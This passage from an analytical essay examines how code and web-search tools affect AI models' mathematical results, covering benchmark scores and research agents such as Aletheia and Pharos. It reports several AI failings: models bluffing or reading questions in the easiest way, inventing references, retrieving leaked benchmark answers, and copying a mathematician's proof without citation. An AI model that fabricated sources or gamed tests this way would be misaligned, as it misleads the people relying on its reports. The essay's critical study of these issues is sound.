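The matrices support part of this guess. At five of the other orders, the sequences have a regularity that very few solutions of the same type would have by chance. Egan and colleagues infer that the search there was limited to sequences with this regularity. They found no sign of such a limit at order 668. It is still hard to see how anyone could have found the 664 signs without running code. There is no public information on whether Claude ran the search, wrote the program for it or only suggested the structure.

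Anthropic disclosed more about a similar, later project. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* describes how Claude Mythos 5 wrote circuit designs as Python programs. An automatic evaluator checked each design and scored it by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates. Claude worked without human input between rounds, and on seven of eight tasks its designs used fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published ones. A general model can therefore do the job Google built AlphaEvolve to do, though in this case it still had an automatic evaluator.

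### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, a few weeks before the Hadamard announcement, Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If this determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be reversed in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that the whole map can then be reversed, which is impossible if the map sends two points to the same place.

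*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Tao's blog What's new, gives the counterexample in full. It sends a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, the case that Liu says experts care about most.

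Tao thought it very unlikely that brute force could have found this map. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients to choose, but 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) gives the same count. A simple score wouldn't help much either. If it measured only how close the determinant was to a constant, the map that leaves every point where it is would score perfectly.

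The map is easier to understand in terms of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors. Any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, with the other two forming the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same cubic, just as three points map to the same point in the counterexample. As long as the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, the pairs stay distinct under small changes to the cubic, so the multiplication can be reversed locally. The remaining difficulty is to choose a part of this set-up that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one choice works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

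A model could plausibly have found this by reasoning in text and doing some algebra. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, reaches a counterexample using only elementary mathematics and no AI. He already knew that one existed, though, which is a large advantage on a problem that had been open for 87 years.

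Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the model used code. Van den Essen wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map, beyond his use of Claude Fable 5. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Claude with work leading to the map. So there was some human direction, but the number of attempts and the tools used are unknown.

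A follow-up result has a clearer record of human involvement. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that someone told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might also have a small counterexample. The model produced one in four variables without further human help, and Claude Fable 5 then found one in three. Even this paper doesn't mention whether either model could run code.

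## Benchmark scores with and without code and web search

The evidence about tools is better for ordinary test questions than for the counterexamples of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published scores for the same model with and without tools. Most of these scores come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which sets 30 questions a year, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, is also important, but its published scores are nearly always for models that could run code.

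OpenAI (2025) announced the scores for o3 and o4-mini with a Python interpreter in April, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave their scores without tools in August. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models that anyone can download. The scores for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page that reproduces part of Anthropic's report on the model. The latest scores are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

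| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools | Tools | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | AIME 2025 | 88.9% | 98.4% | Python | 86% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5% | Python | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | AIME 2025 | 92.5% | 97.9% | Not itemised | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | AIME 2025 | 91.7% | 98.7% | Not itemised | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Humanity's Last Exam | 14.9% | 19.0% | Not itemised | 5% |
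| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | Humanity's Last Exam | 10.9% | 17.3% | Not itemised | 7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8% | 64.7% | Web search and code | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Humanity's Last Exam | Not given | 57.2% | Not itemised | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | FrontierMath | Not given | 26.3% | Python | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Not given | 97.6% | Python in Epoch's standard test | – |

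Tools raised the score in all seven pairs. The scores for Humanity's Last Exam cover the whole exam, so they don't show how much tools helped with its mathematics questions.

### Reading a gain near the ceiling

Python raised o3's AIME score by 9.5 points, and the most it could have added was 11.1. The last column of the table takes this limit into account by dividing the gain by the errors that the model made without tools:

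(98.4 − 88.9) / (100 − 88.9) ≈ 0.86

With Python, the average number of questions o3 missed on a 30-question AIME set fell from about three to about half a question. With search and code, Claude Mythos Preview gained 7.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, almost as many as o3 gained on the AIME, but this removed only 18% of its errors.

The share of errors removed matters most when a long argument needs every step to be right. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right independently with o3's success rate on the AIME. The whole argument would be right about 10% of the time without Python and about 72% of the time with it. The steps of a research proof aren't AIME questions, but when accuracy is already near 100%, a few more percentage points can make a big difference to a long piece of work.

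This measure is also unstable. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so o3's improvement amounts to about three questions from a single year. Running the test many times evens out random variation in the model's answers, but not the effect of which questions the organisers chose. For example, tools removed 72% of gpt-oss-120b's errors on the 2025 questions but only 19% on the 2024 questions, where its score rose from 95.8% to 96.6%. The model's knowledge cutoff is June 2024, after that year's contest, so its training data may have included some of the answers, making tools less useful.

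Later models leave even less room for improvement. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 AIME without tools, missing fewer than two of 30 questions, so the test can't measure much of the value of tools for a model that strong.

OpenAI warned in April 2025 against comparing AIME scores with and without tools, because a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier, and its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) repeated the warning. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* argues that developers shouldn't report AIME scores with Python at all, because students take the exam by hand. These are good reasons not to rank a model with Python against a student or another model without it. They don't apply to comparing the same model's scores with and without Python, since that comparison is meant to measure how much easier the computer makes the exam.

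### Longer reasoning in place of tools

Users can set the gpt-oss models to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how much text they write before answering. OpenAI tested each setting with and without tools, so its results show whether longer reasoning can make up for missing tools. On the 2025 AIME the scores were:

| Reasoning effort | gpt-oss-120b, no tools | gpt-oss-120b, tools | gpt-oss-20b, no tools | gpt-oss-20b, tools |
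|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4% | 72.9% | 37.1% | 57.5% |
| Medium | 80.0% | 91.6% | 72.1% | 90.4% |
| High | 92.5% | 97.9% | 91.7% | 98.7% |

Tools added 22.5 points to the larger model's score at low effort but only 5.4 at high effort. Raising effort by one level without tools always improved the score more than adding tools at the original level. At medium effort with tools, for instance, the larger model scored 91.6%, just below the 92.5% it scored at high effort without them. The same pattern held for both models on the 2024 questions. The one exception on Humanity's Last Exam was that the larger model did slightly better at low effort with tools (9.1%) than at medium effort without them (8.6%).

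A developer who withheld tools from these models could therefore have made up for it on the AIME by letting them reason for longer, except at the highest reasoning setting. This takes a lot of extra computation, since OpenAI found that each doubling of the reasoning length generally adds roughly the same number of points. The highest scores came from combining long reasoning with tools.

Better models have also made up for missing tools. GPT-5 scored 24.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools in August 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools the following year. This 32-point rise is about four times what tools added to Mythos's score. The comparison is rough, because the models come from different companies and the tests may have differed in their details, but it suggests that a developer without tools would have been months rather than years behind on this exam.

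### What code does

Code is especially useful on the AIME because only the final answer counts. For example, an AIME-style problem might be to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 97 is a multiple of 17. In base *b*, 97 stands for 9*b* + 7 and 17 stands for *b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56. Because *b* is above 9, *b* + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70.

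A model with Python could skip the algebra. A two-line program that tries every base up to a million finds only 21 and 49. The AIME would give this answer full marks, but an olympiad grader would want the argument about 56, because the search doesn't prove that no larger base works.

Code can help a model find an answer without proving it, as with Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad. The AIME and FrontierMath both accept answers without proofs, so a large gain from Python on either is weak evidence that Python would help a model write proofs.

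Code can still contribute to problems that require some insight. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) examined solutions by a small model they had trained to use Python and found that it used code in three ways. Sometimes it reasoned its way to a simpler problem and then ran a search. On one geometry question, it derived an equation without code and then used Python to test every pair of whole numbers that might satisfy it. Sometimes it used code to explore, as on a question where it guessed from a simple case that the answer was √3, tested the guess numerically on other cases, and then turned to an algebraic proof. In other cases it already had a method and used Python only for long calculations where it might have made mistakes.

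The exploratory use is closest to what a mathematician does with a computer, and it could help with proofs too.

### When search finds the answer

Web search can give a model a theorem or definition that it can't state accurately on its own. It can also lead the model to a page with the answer to the test question. OpenAI found that its models sometimes got answers this way on Humanity's Last Exam, for example from blog posts that included sample questions.

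OpenAI responded by blocking websites where it had seen this happen. It also had another model check every attempt for the use of pages whose main purpose was to give the exact answer, such as an official marking key or leaked solutions. If the tested model had used one, OpenAI marked the attempt wrong. It allowed textbooks, papers and reputable articles, even if they contained the answer. OpenAI didn't say how many attempts it rejected, but most involved problems whose exact solutions were on several websites unrelated to the exam.

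Anthropic took similar precautions for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, in search results and when the model tried to open them directly. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed every transcript, and Anthropic marked an attempt wrong if the model was confirmed to have retrieved the answer from such a source.

These checks could leave the score with tools too high or too low. A leaked answer that the reviewer overlooks raises the score, while a model loses a mark for finding a leaked answer even if it would have solved the question anyway. The published scores aren't enough to tell which effect was larger, so part of Mythos's 7.9-point gain might come from contamination, or the true gain might be a little higher.

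Even with a perfect filter, scores wouldn't show whether a model found a result or worked it out. OpenAI's rule depends on a page's purpose, so a model can earn full marks by copying the answer from a research paper. That would be useful to mathematicians, since it saves them from proving something twice. But solving an open problem takes a different ability, because no paper contains the answer.

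Comparing a tool-free score from one leaderboard with a score achieved with tools from another can also be misleading, because the two may cover different sets of questions. *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that Scale AI's official leaderboard focuses on models without tools, and that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions.

### FrontierMath, where Python comes as standard

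All scores from Epoch AI's standard test on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, are for models that could run code. Epoch AI asks for answers that a program can check, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a standard prompt that lets the model think, run any Python code it likes and submit an answer when it is confident, within a limit of a million tokens. Epoch AI also supplies software packages for algebra, networks and high-precision arithmetic, and stops any single run of code after 30 seconds. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* used the same kind of prompt.

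These scores rose quickly in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 early in the year. By the time of the article, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had corrected twelve faulty problems in June and removed seven more, leaving about 40, so Astra missed only one.

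The corrections are too few to explain a rise from below 10% to nearly 100%. Access to Python alone can't explain it either, because Epoch's standard test had always included Python. Most of the improvement must have come from better models, though they may have been better partly because they used Python more skillfully.

OpenAI's table doesn't include a tool-free Tier 4 score for Astra or for any of the rival models it lists. Epoch's standard test doesn't provide one either, because it gives models access to Python. A model that solves 40 of these problems with Python might solve 35 without it, or 10. Tier 4 scores are therefore not evidence of whether a text-only model can do mathematics at this level.

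Removing the Python tool from Epoch's test wouldn't quite make it tool-free, because Epoch has the model submit its answer as a Python function that returns the result. A model with no interpreter could write a function that does a long calculation, which Epoch's computer would then run. The model wouldn't see the output, so it couldn't use this to explore, but it would still have some computation done for it. A proper tool-free test would have to require the model to submit the answer itself.

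Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the original problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. One run was in the ChatGPT web app, with both code and web search, and the other used Epoch's usual set-up, with code but no search. Epoch allows search because the problems aren't public and looking up papers is legitimate.

The two runs solved eight problems between them, four in both runs and two in each run alone. Search made no obvious difference for this model, but with so few successes, chance could easily hide a modest benefit. The web app may also have differed from Epoch's set-up in other ways. Search might matter more for a stronger model that could use an obscure theorem if it found one.

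These two runs also provide evidence about a different kind of contamination. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used, along with their solutions. GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 and five of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. It should have done better on the 28 if OpenAI's access had helped it.

Details of the test set-up can change a score more than any tool in the main table does. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems when prompted to use Python, while the same model solved only 11% when Epoch tested it with its own software. That gap of about 21 points is more than twice o3's gain from Python on the AIME. If one organisation had tested a model with tools and another without, a reader could easily have mistaken such a gap for the effect of the tools.

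Epoch AI's newer test of open problems gives models more tools. *About FrontierMath* (2026) lists Python, a command line and web search. Each model makes four attempts at every problem and can write up to a million tokens per attempt. Epoch also plans to try techniques from recent AI discoveries so that its scores reflect more of what the models can do.

### Unequal budgets and habits from training

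Comparing the same model with and without tools can still be unfair if one condition allows more tokens. With tools, Anthropic let Claude Mythos Preview use up to three million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, and software condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens so the model could continue. *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the condition without tools only as "reasoning only" and gives no matching allowance. Some of the 7.9-point difference may therefore have come from working longer. The gpt-oss results show how much working longer can affect scores.

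Habits from training can also distort a tool-free score. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a web browser and Python, but also to work without them when the instructions don't include them. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) gave the larger model 651 passages of reasoning from records of its own coding work, without defining any tools. The model still tried to call a tool for running commands in 4.8% of cases, and less often tried to call others it had apparently learned in training.

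These were coding tasks and did not measure the effect on mathematics, but a model that plans its solution around a calculator it doesn't have could well get stuck.

Frequent tool use also isn't evidence that a model needs tools. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares gpt-oss-120b with MiniMax-M2.7 when both could run code. Each scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, and their scores were within about a point on two other sets of contest problems. Yet gpt-oss-120b ran code on 99.7% of problems, and MiniMax-M2.7 on only 66.4%. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer answers on average, so it may have worked out in text some of what gpt-oss-120b computed in Python.

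Tools can lower a score. In programming contests, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort had a rating of 1366 without a terminal and 1251 with one. The terminal helped at medium and high effort, so the model may need to do enough reasoning to use a tool well.

### A proof that tools extend what fits in a budget

Lin and Xu also try to prove that tools let a language model do things it otherwise couldn't. They begin with an earlier theorem that reinforcement learning can't teach a model a solution it has no chance of writing, because the model never earns a reward for that solution. They argue that a tool avoids this limit because part of the solution comes from outside the model.

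Their first example is an idealised version of the functions used in cryptography, a black box that assigns each input a random string of *m* bits. A model that can call the function always gets the right string, while a model without it has to guess. If the first model writes a particular solution with probability *p*, the second writes it with probability

*p* × 2^(−*m*)

For a 20-bit string, that is about a million times less likely. The argument works, but it doesn't help much in judging mathematical ability, because mathematicians rarely need a random string that reasoning could not produce.

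The second theorem is more relevant because it concerns a fixed budget of tokens, which covers the question, everything the model writes and everything that passes to and from the tool. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, however long it runs. A model working in text has to write out every check. At ten tokens per check, Epoch's limit of a million tokens would be enough for 100,000 numbers, or 1% of the total. However large the budget, some problems are big enough that the text-only model runs out of tokens and the model with Python does not.

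Lin and Xu conclude that tools are necessary, but the theorem is about methods, and a problem may have more than one. For example, a text-only model can't add up the whole numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time within a million tokens, but it can use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 in a single line. Much of mathematics consists of finding short arguments like this to replace long calculations.

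The theorem therefore matters most for problems with no known short argument, though it doesn't show how many research problems are of this kind. The Four Color Theorem is an example, since its known proofs rely on a computer to go through many cases. A text-only model would have to find a proof that no human has found, or write out far more cases than it has room for.

### Testing the theory on a small model

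Lin and Xu then tested their theory on Qwen3-8B, a small public model. They trained one version to use Python on 10,000 problems and gave it up to 256 attempts at each test problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which measures whether a model can solve it at all rather than how reliably.

Of 512 of the hardest problems in a collection of olympiad-level questions, about 79 (15.4%) were solvable only for the model with Python and about nine (1.8%) only for the model without it. The model with Python may have lost those nine because training changes a model's habits, even though it can always choose not to run code. Some of the nine may also just have been bad luck.

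They also checked whether the gains came only from problems that suit a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each problem from 1 (depends on abstract insight) to 5 (solvable with a textbook algorithm). The gap was widest on the problems with the highest ratings. But even on those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python did about 9% better after 256 attempts, which is the study's best evidence that code helps with more than calculation.

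This comparison has a serious weakness, however, because the model with Python had been through reinforcement learning and the text-only model was the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version in the same way and compared its accuracy during training, but they didn't include it in the test with 256 attempts. They cite earlier research in which text-only reinforcement learning made a model more reliable on a single attempt, but the model without that training solved more problems given enough attempts. If that also holds here, the ordinary model was the stronger baseline. Without a direct test, training could still explain why the model with Python solved some of the 79 extra problems.

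The token limit also favored Python. Each answer could be at most 16,384 tokens long, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a larger model, uses more than 20,000 on an average AIME problem. With a higher limit, a text-only model might have solved some of the problems that seemed to require code. The experiment supports the theorem's prediction that tools help under a tight token limit, but it can't show what would happen under a generous one.

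Lin and Xu also tried to make the model use Python more by adjusting the training to favor correct answers in which it ran code early. On the 2025 AIME, the first use of code moved from about 4,000 tokens into the answer to about 1,000, and the average number of runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one difficult problem, the median rose from two runs to 13. The model's accuracy stayed about the same, so for this model and this exam, one or two runs of code per problem seem to have worked as well as several.

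## Research agents compared with the models inside them

In most benchmark tests of tools, a model is given a question with a known answer, and the test ends when it answers. A research agent works for longer, sometimes for days, and its harness lets a model search the literature, keep notes, and check and revise its proofs. In 2026 several groups built such agents for mathematics, and some also tested the model on the same problems without the agent.

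### How Aletheia works

Google DeepMind's Aletheia was developed from Gemini Deep Think, which had won gold at the 2025 olympiad. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts, each of which calls a Gemini model: a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that looks for errors, and a reviser that corrects them. A solution with minor faults goes to the reviser, while one with a critical flaw goes back to the generator (Google DeepMind, 2026). The cycle ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. Aletheia works in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker, but it can search Google, read web pages and run Python.

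The team separated the verifier from the generator because the model could find flaws in a finished proof that it had missed while writing. They suggest this may happen because training encourages the model to bluff, or because a long stretch of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

This part of the design doesn't need tools. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 93% with all its tools switched off, while Deep Think reached at most 90%, even with more computation. Aletheia also beat Deep Think at every level of computation on a private set of doctoral-level exercises. It answered fewer than 60% of these exercises and got more than 82% of its answers right, so it solved roughly half. Feng and colleagues don't say that its tools were also off for the exercises.

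Deep Think itself had also improved a great deal. The January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the computation to match the earlier model's olympiad scores. With a very large amount of computation and no internet access, it solved Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, the tiling problem that the gold-medal models had missed. Its knowledge cutoff was before that olympiad, so it probably hadn't seen a solution, though the team doesn't claim this because the problem had been public for six months. The team also doesn't say whether the model could use code in this run. Still, the result makes it more likely that the 2025 models missed Problem 6 because they weren't good enough rather than because they lacked tools.

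### What search and Python added

Without search, the model often made up references. When the team asked it about a property of a certain knot, it cited a theorem from a paper that doesn't exist, crediting it to two real mathematicians and giving a journal, volume and page numbers.

Internet access alone didn't stop the model from inventing papers. It invented far fewer only after the team had trained it extensively to use search. It then made subtler mistakes, such as citing a real paper for a result that the paper doesn't contain. In one answer, it attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper where the result can't be found. Readers have to check the cited paper itself to catch this kind of error, whereas a quick search is enough to catch an invented paper.

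Python reduced calculation errors only slightly. Feng and colleagues think this is because the model was already good at calculating. They give no figures for the effect of either tool. Python had helped o3 far more on the AIME, where only the final answer counts.

### Seven hundred problems from Erdős's list

In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open in an online database of Erdős's questions. Developers usually report only their successes, so this study is rare evidence of how often an agent fails.

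| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| New solutions to all or part of a problem | 4 |

More than two-thirds of the answers that mathematicians could grade were wrong, although Aletheia's verifier had accepted them. Another quarter answered a different question from the one Erdős meant, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues observe that the model tends to interpret ambiguous questions in the way that makes them easiest to answer.

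For five of the 13 useful answers, Aletheia found an already published solution. For four more, it wrote its own proof, and the mathematicians later found an existing one. The remaining four were new as far as the team could tell, but the team's experts thought none was enough for a research paper by itself. Many of Erdős's open problems seem to be obscure rather than difficult. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of them, and its authors apparently didn't know that Erdős had asked the question.

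Aletheia therefore produced something new on about 0.6% of the problems. It worked without help, but people had to do a lot of checking afterwards. The run ended on 9 December, and a team of mathematicians took until about 21 December just to narrow down the answers for the specialists.

### Deep Think on the same problems

The team then gave Deep Think the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered usefully. Deep Think used the same underlying model and about twice as much computation per problem, and it solved eight.

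This probably exaggerates Aletheia's advantage, because the team chose the problems from Aletheia's successes. If Aletheia solved each of them in only 60% of runs, a second run would solve about eight of the 13 on average, as many as Deep Think solved. A fairer test would have run both systems on all 700 problems, or at least run Aletheia again on the 13.

The individual results are more informative than the total:

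| What Aletheia did | Problems | Also solved by Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Found a published solution | 5 | 1 |
| Wrote a proof, but an earlier one existed | 4 | 4 |
| Found a new solution to all or part | 4 | 3 |

Deep Think failed on four of the five problems where Aletheia had found the solution in the literature, but on only one of the eight where Aletheia had produced its own argument. If Deep Think's eight successes had been spread at random over the 13 problems, a split at least this uneven in this direction would happen about 3% of the time. This suggests that Aletheia's main advantage was search, which mostly helped it find existing answers. The team had switched off Deep Think's tools in earlier tests, but doesn't say whether it did so here.

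The results on longer research projects were more favorable to the agent. One project studied eigenweights, which are constants from arithmetic geometry. The 2025 gold-medal model had already worked out one family of them, after earlier models had failed. The mathematicians liked its solution better than their own and put it in their paper. One of them, Tony Feng, then asked Aletheia about three more general cases. It solved all three with methods from another field, and Feng wrote up the results. Deep Think used the same underlying model and a similar total amount of computation, but failed on all three.

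Deep Think did better on three of the other four projects. It reproduced one result, essentially reproduced another, and proved a weaker but satisfactory version of a third. On the fourth, it solved the first part but not the more important second part, for which Aletheia had outlined a strategy. Feng and colleagues had picked these projects because Aletheia had helped with them, and they don't report running Aletheia on them without search. The comparison therefore can't show whether the difference came from search or from the cycle of checking and revision.

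### First Proof

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published a cleaner test, *First Proof*, in February. It contained ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas for larger proofs. They had solved all ten but kept the answers encrypted for about a week.

Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of Aletheia on different Gemini models. Both worked without human help. The team then used its own expertise to pick a preferred answer to each problem, and asked mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, to assess the results. A majority accepted the answers to six of the ten problems.

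OpenAI initially claimed six solutions from an unreleased model. Experts accepted five of them, but the other turned out to be flawed. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI used limited human supervision to evaluate the model's attempts and select the best.

| Problem | Aletheia, first version | Aletheia, second version | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answer | No answer | Not claimed |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Flawed |
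| 3 | No answer | No answer | Not claimed |
| 4 | No answer | No answer | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question | Correct |
| 6 | No answer | No answer | Correct |
| 7 | Flawed | Correct | Not claimed |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts | Not claimed |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Aletheia's total of six combines the results of two versions, one of which solved four problems and the other five. OpenAI's model solved two problems that neither version of Aletheia could answer. The organisers did not verify that the systems worked without human help, and did not grade the answers. Aletheia's six solutions against OpenAI's five are therefore not evidence that either system was better.

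Problem 7 was the hardest that Aletheia solved, and took at least ten times as much computation as anything it had done before. It also exposed a weakness in the checking. The first version's proof assumed without justification that a rule about multiplying Euler characteristics applied to the space. In a final check, Gemini marked the proof as fixable and revised it, but the revision was still wrong. Sun later ran a stricter checker on a shortened version of this proof, which it rejected in nine of ten runs.

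Public models provide a rough baseline. In the organisers' own tests, GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problems 9 and 10 without a special harness. Two people also solved Problem 10 with the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think by sampling its outputs and combining the best ones. Each version of Aletheia therefore solved two or three more problems than the best public model alone, though the underlying models differed.

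### The second batch

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses on ten new problems. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The harnesses called public models over the internet and could download some papers. About 30 specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

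Together, the four systems solved seven problems. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on its base model, at a substantial financial cost. Their conclusion is more reliable than a developer's claim about its own agent because they built none of the systems. But the choice of problems may have favored the harnesses. The organizers had first given candidate problems to several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. A harness built on one of them could therefore hardly have done worse than the model did in that trial. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not among the models tested in the trial.

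Access to the literature also caused problems. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had already published for a related theorem. Several of the answers copied his wording, in places line by line, and never cited his paper. The referees also found that the agents were careful with routine steps but vague about the hardest ones. Some answers cited papers that did not contain the results claimed.

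*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) later reported results on the same ten problems. A plain model passed four, OpenAI's coding agent Codex six, an agent called Danus seven, and the paper's own agent, Ansatz, all ten. These figures suggest more elaborate harnesses help, but one of Ansatz's passes was for a partial result, and a model verified the other nine. The organisers had published the solutions on 10 June, so an agent with web access might have found them.

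### Rethlas, Danus and Pharos

Liu compares three agents with the same models, or close variants, used through their web interfaces. He helped build all three agents. The simplest is Rethlas, the generate–verify harness that produced the 44-minute algebra proof described earlier. It has a search engine covering 8.5 million published mathematical statements, but switches the engine off every other round so that the model also works independently.

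Rethlas's algebra proof contained a small error of the same kind as Aletheia's later citation mistakes. The harness requires the full statement of every outside theorem, and the one this proof needed was in a copyrighted book. Rethlas cited a survey instead, but the survey's version leaves out the part the proof needs.

Rethlas also disproved a conjecture about matroids, which are structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors. With Rethlas, GPT-5.6 Sol found a counterexample in about five hours. In the web interface, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't finish, even at the Ultra setting, which runs extra agents in parallel. Human mathematicians then turned the counterexample into a general method and used it to disprove a second conjecture, a connection Rethlas hadn't found.

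In Danus, one agent plans the work and assigns small problems to between three and nine workers, each a copy of Rethlas's generator. A separate agent checks every claim before it enters the fact graph, a shared record of which results depend on which. If a result turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it along with everything built on it. The Google system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) also has a coordinating agent that delegates to parallel workstreams.

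On another problem about matroids, GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress in its web interface, and three runs of Rethlas failed. Danus solved it with seven workers in about five days, including about 50 hours of active work. The verifier accepted 3,157 results, and the final proof used 499 of them.

Pharos is a version of Danus for stronger models. Its main test was a problem about curves on smooth geometric spaces called projective varieties. Running on GPT-6 Astra without human help, Pharos proved in 19 hours and 57 minutes that if a certain number attached to a curve is positive, then a rational curve, which is an especially simple kind, passes through every point of the original curve. Three mathematicians had tried GPT-6 Astra Pro in its web interface and failed to get a solution, even after many rounds of guidance. Pharos accepted 273 intermediate results, but only four appear in the final proof.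 With hints from experts, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes. The proof also gives a new route to the Hartshorne conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved by other means.

The systems differed in tools and in how much people helped:

| System | Tools | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, First Proof | Web search, Python | None during the runs; people chose between answers |
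| OpenAI's model, First Proof | Not disclosed | Limited supervision and choice of outputs |
| Rethlas, Liu's tests | Theorem search, web search | Problem statement only |
| Danus | Theorem search, web search; no large calculations | Occasional input possible |
| Pharos, Hartshorne run | Literature search, code | None during the run |
| Web interfaces, Liu's tests | Web search, code | From a single prompt to many rounds of guidance |

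### What the web-interface comparisons measure

These comparisons provide little evidence about text-only models because the web interfaces already included search and code. Pharos mainly added more time, more copies of the model, and a way to organise their work.

Danus also used far more computation than the web interface. Liu estimates that a chat takes minutes and a Rethlas run takes one to five hours, while 12 hours of Danus or Pharos uses about a week's allowance on a Pro subscription. If all seven Danus workers were busy throughout the 50 active hours, they did a total of 350 hours of work. Nobody gave the web interface 350 hours on the same problem, or ran it hundreds of times and had a verifier choose the best answer.

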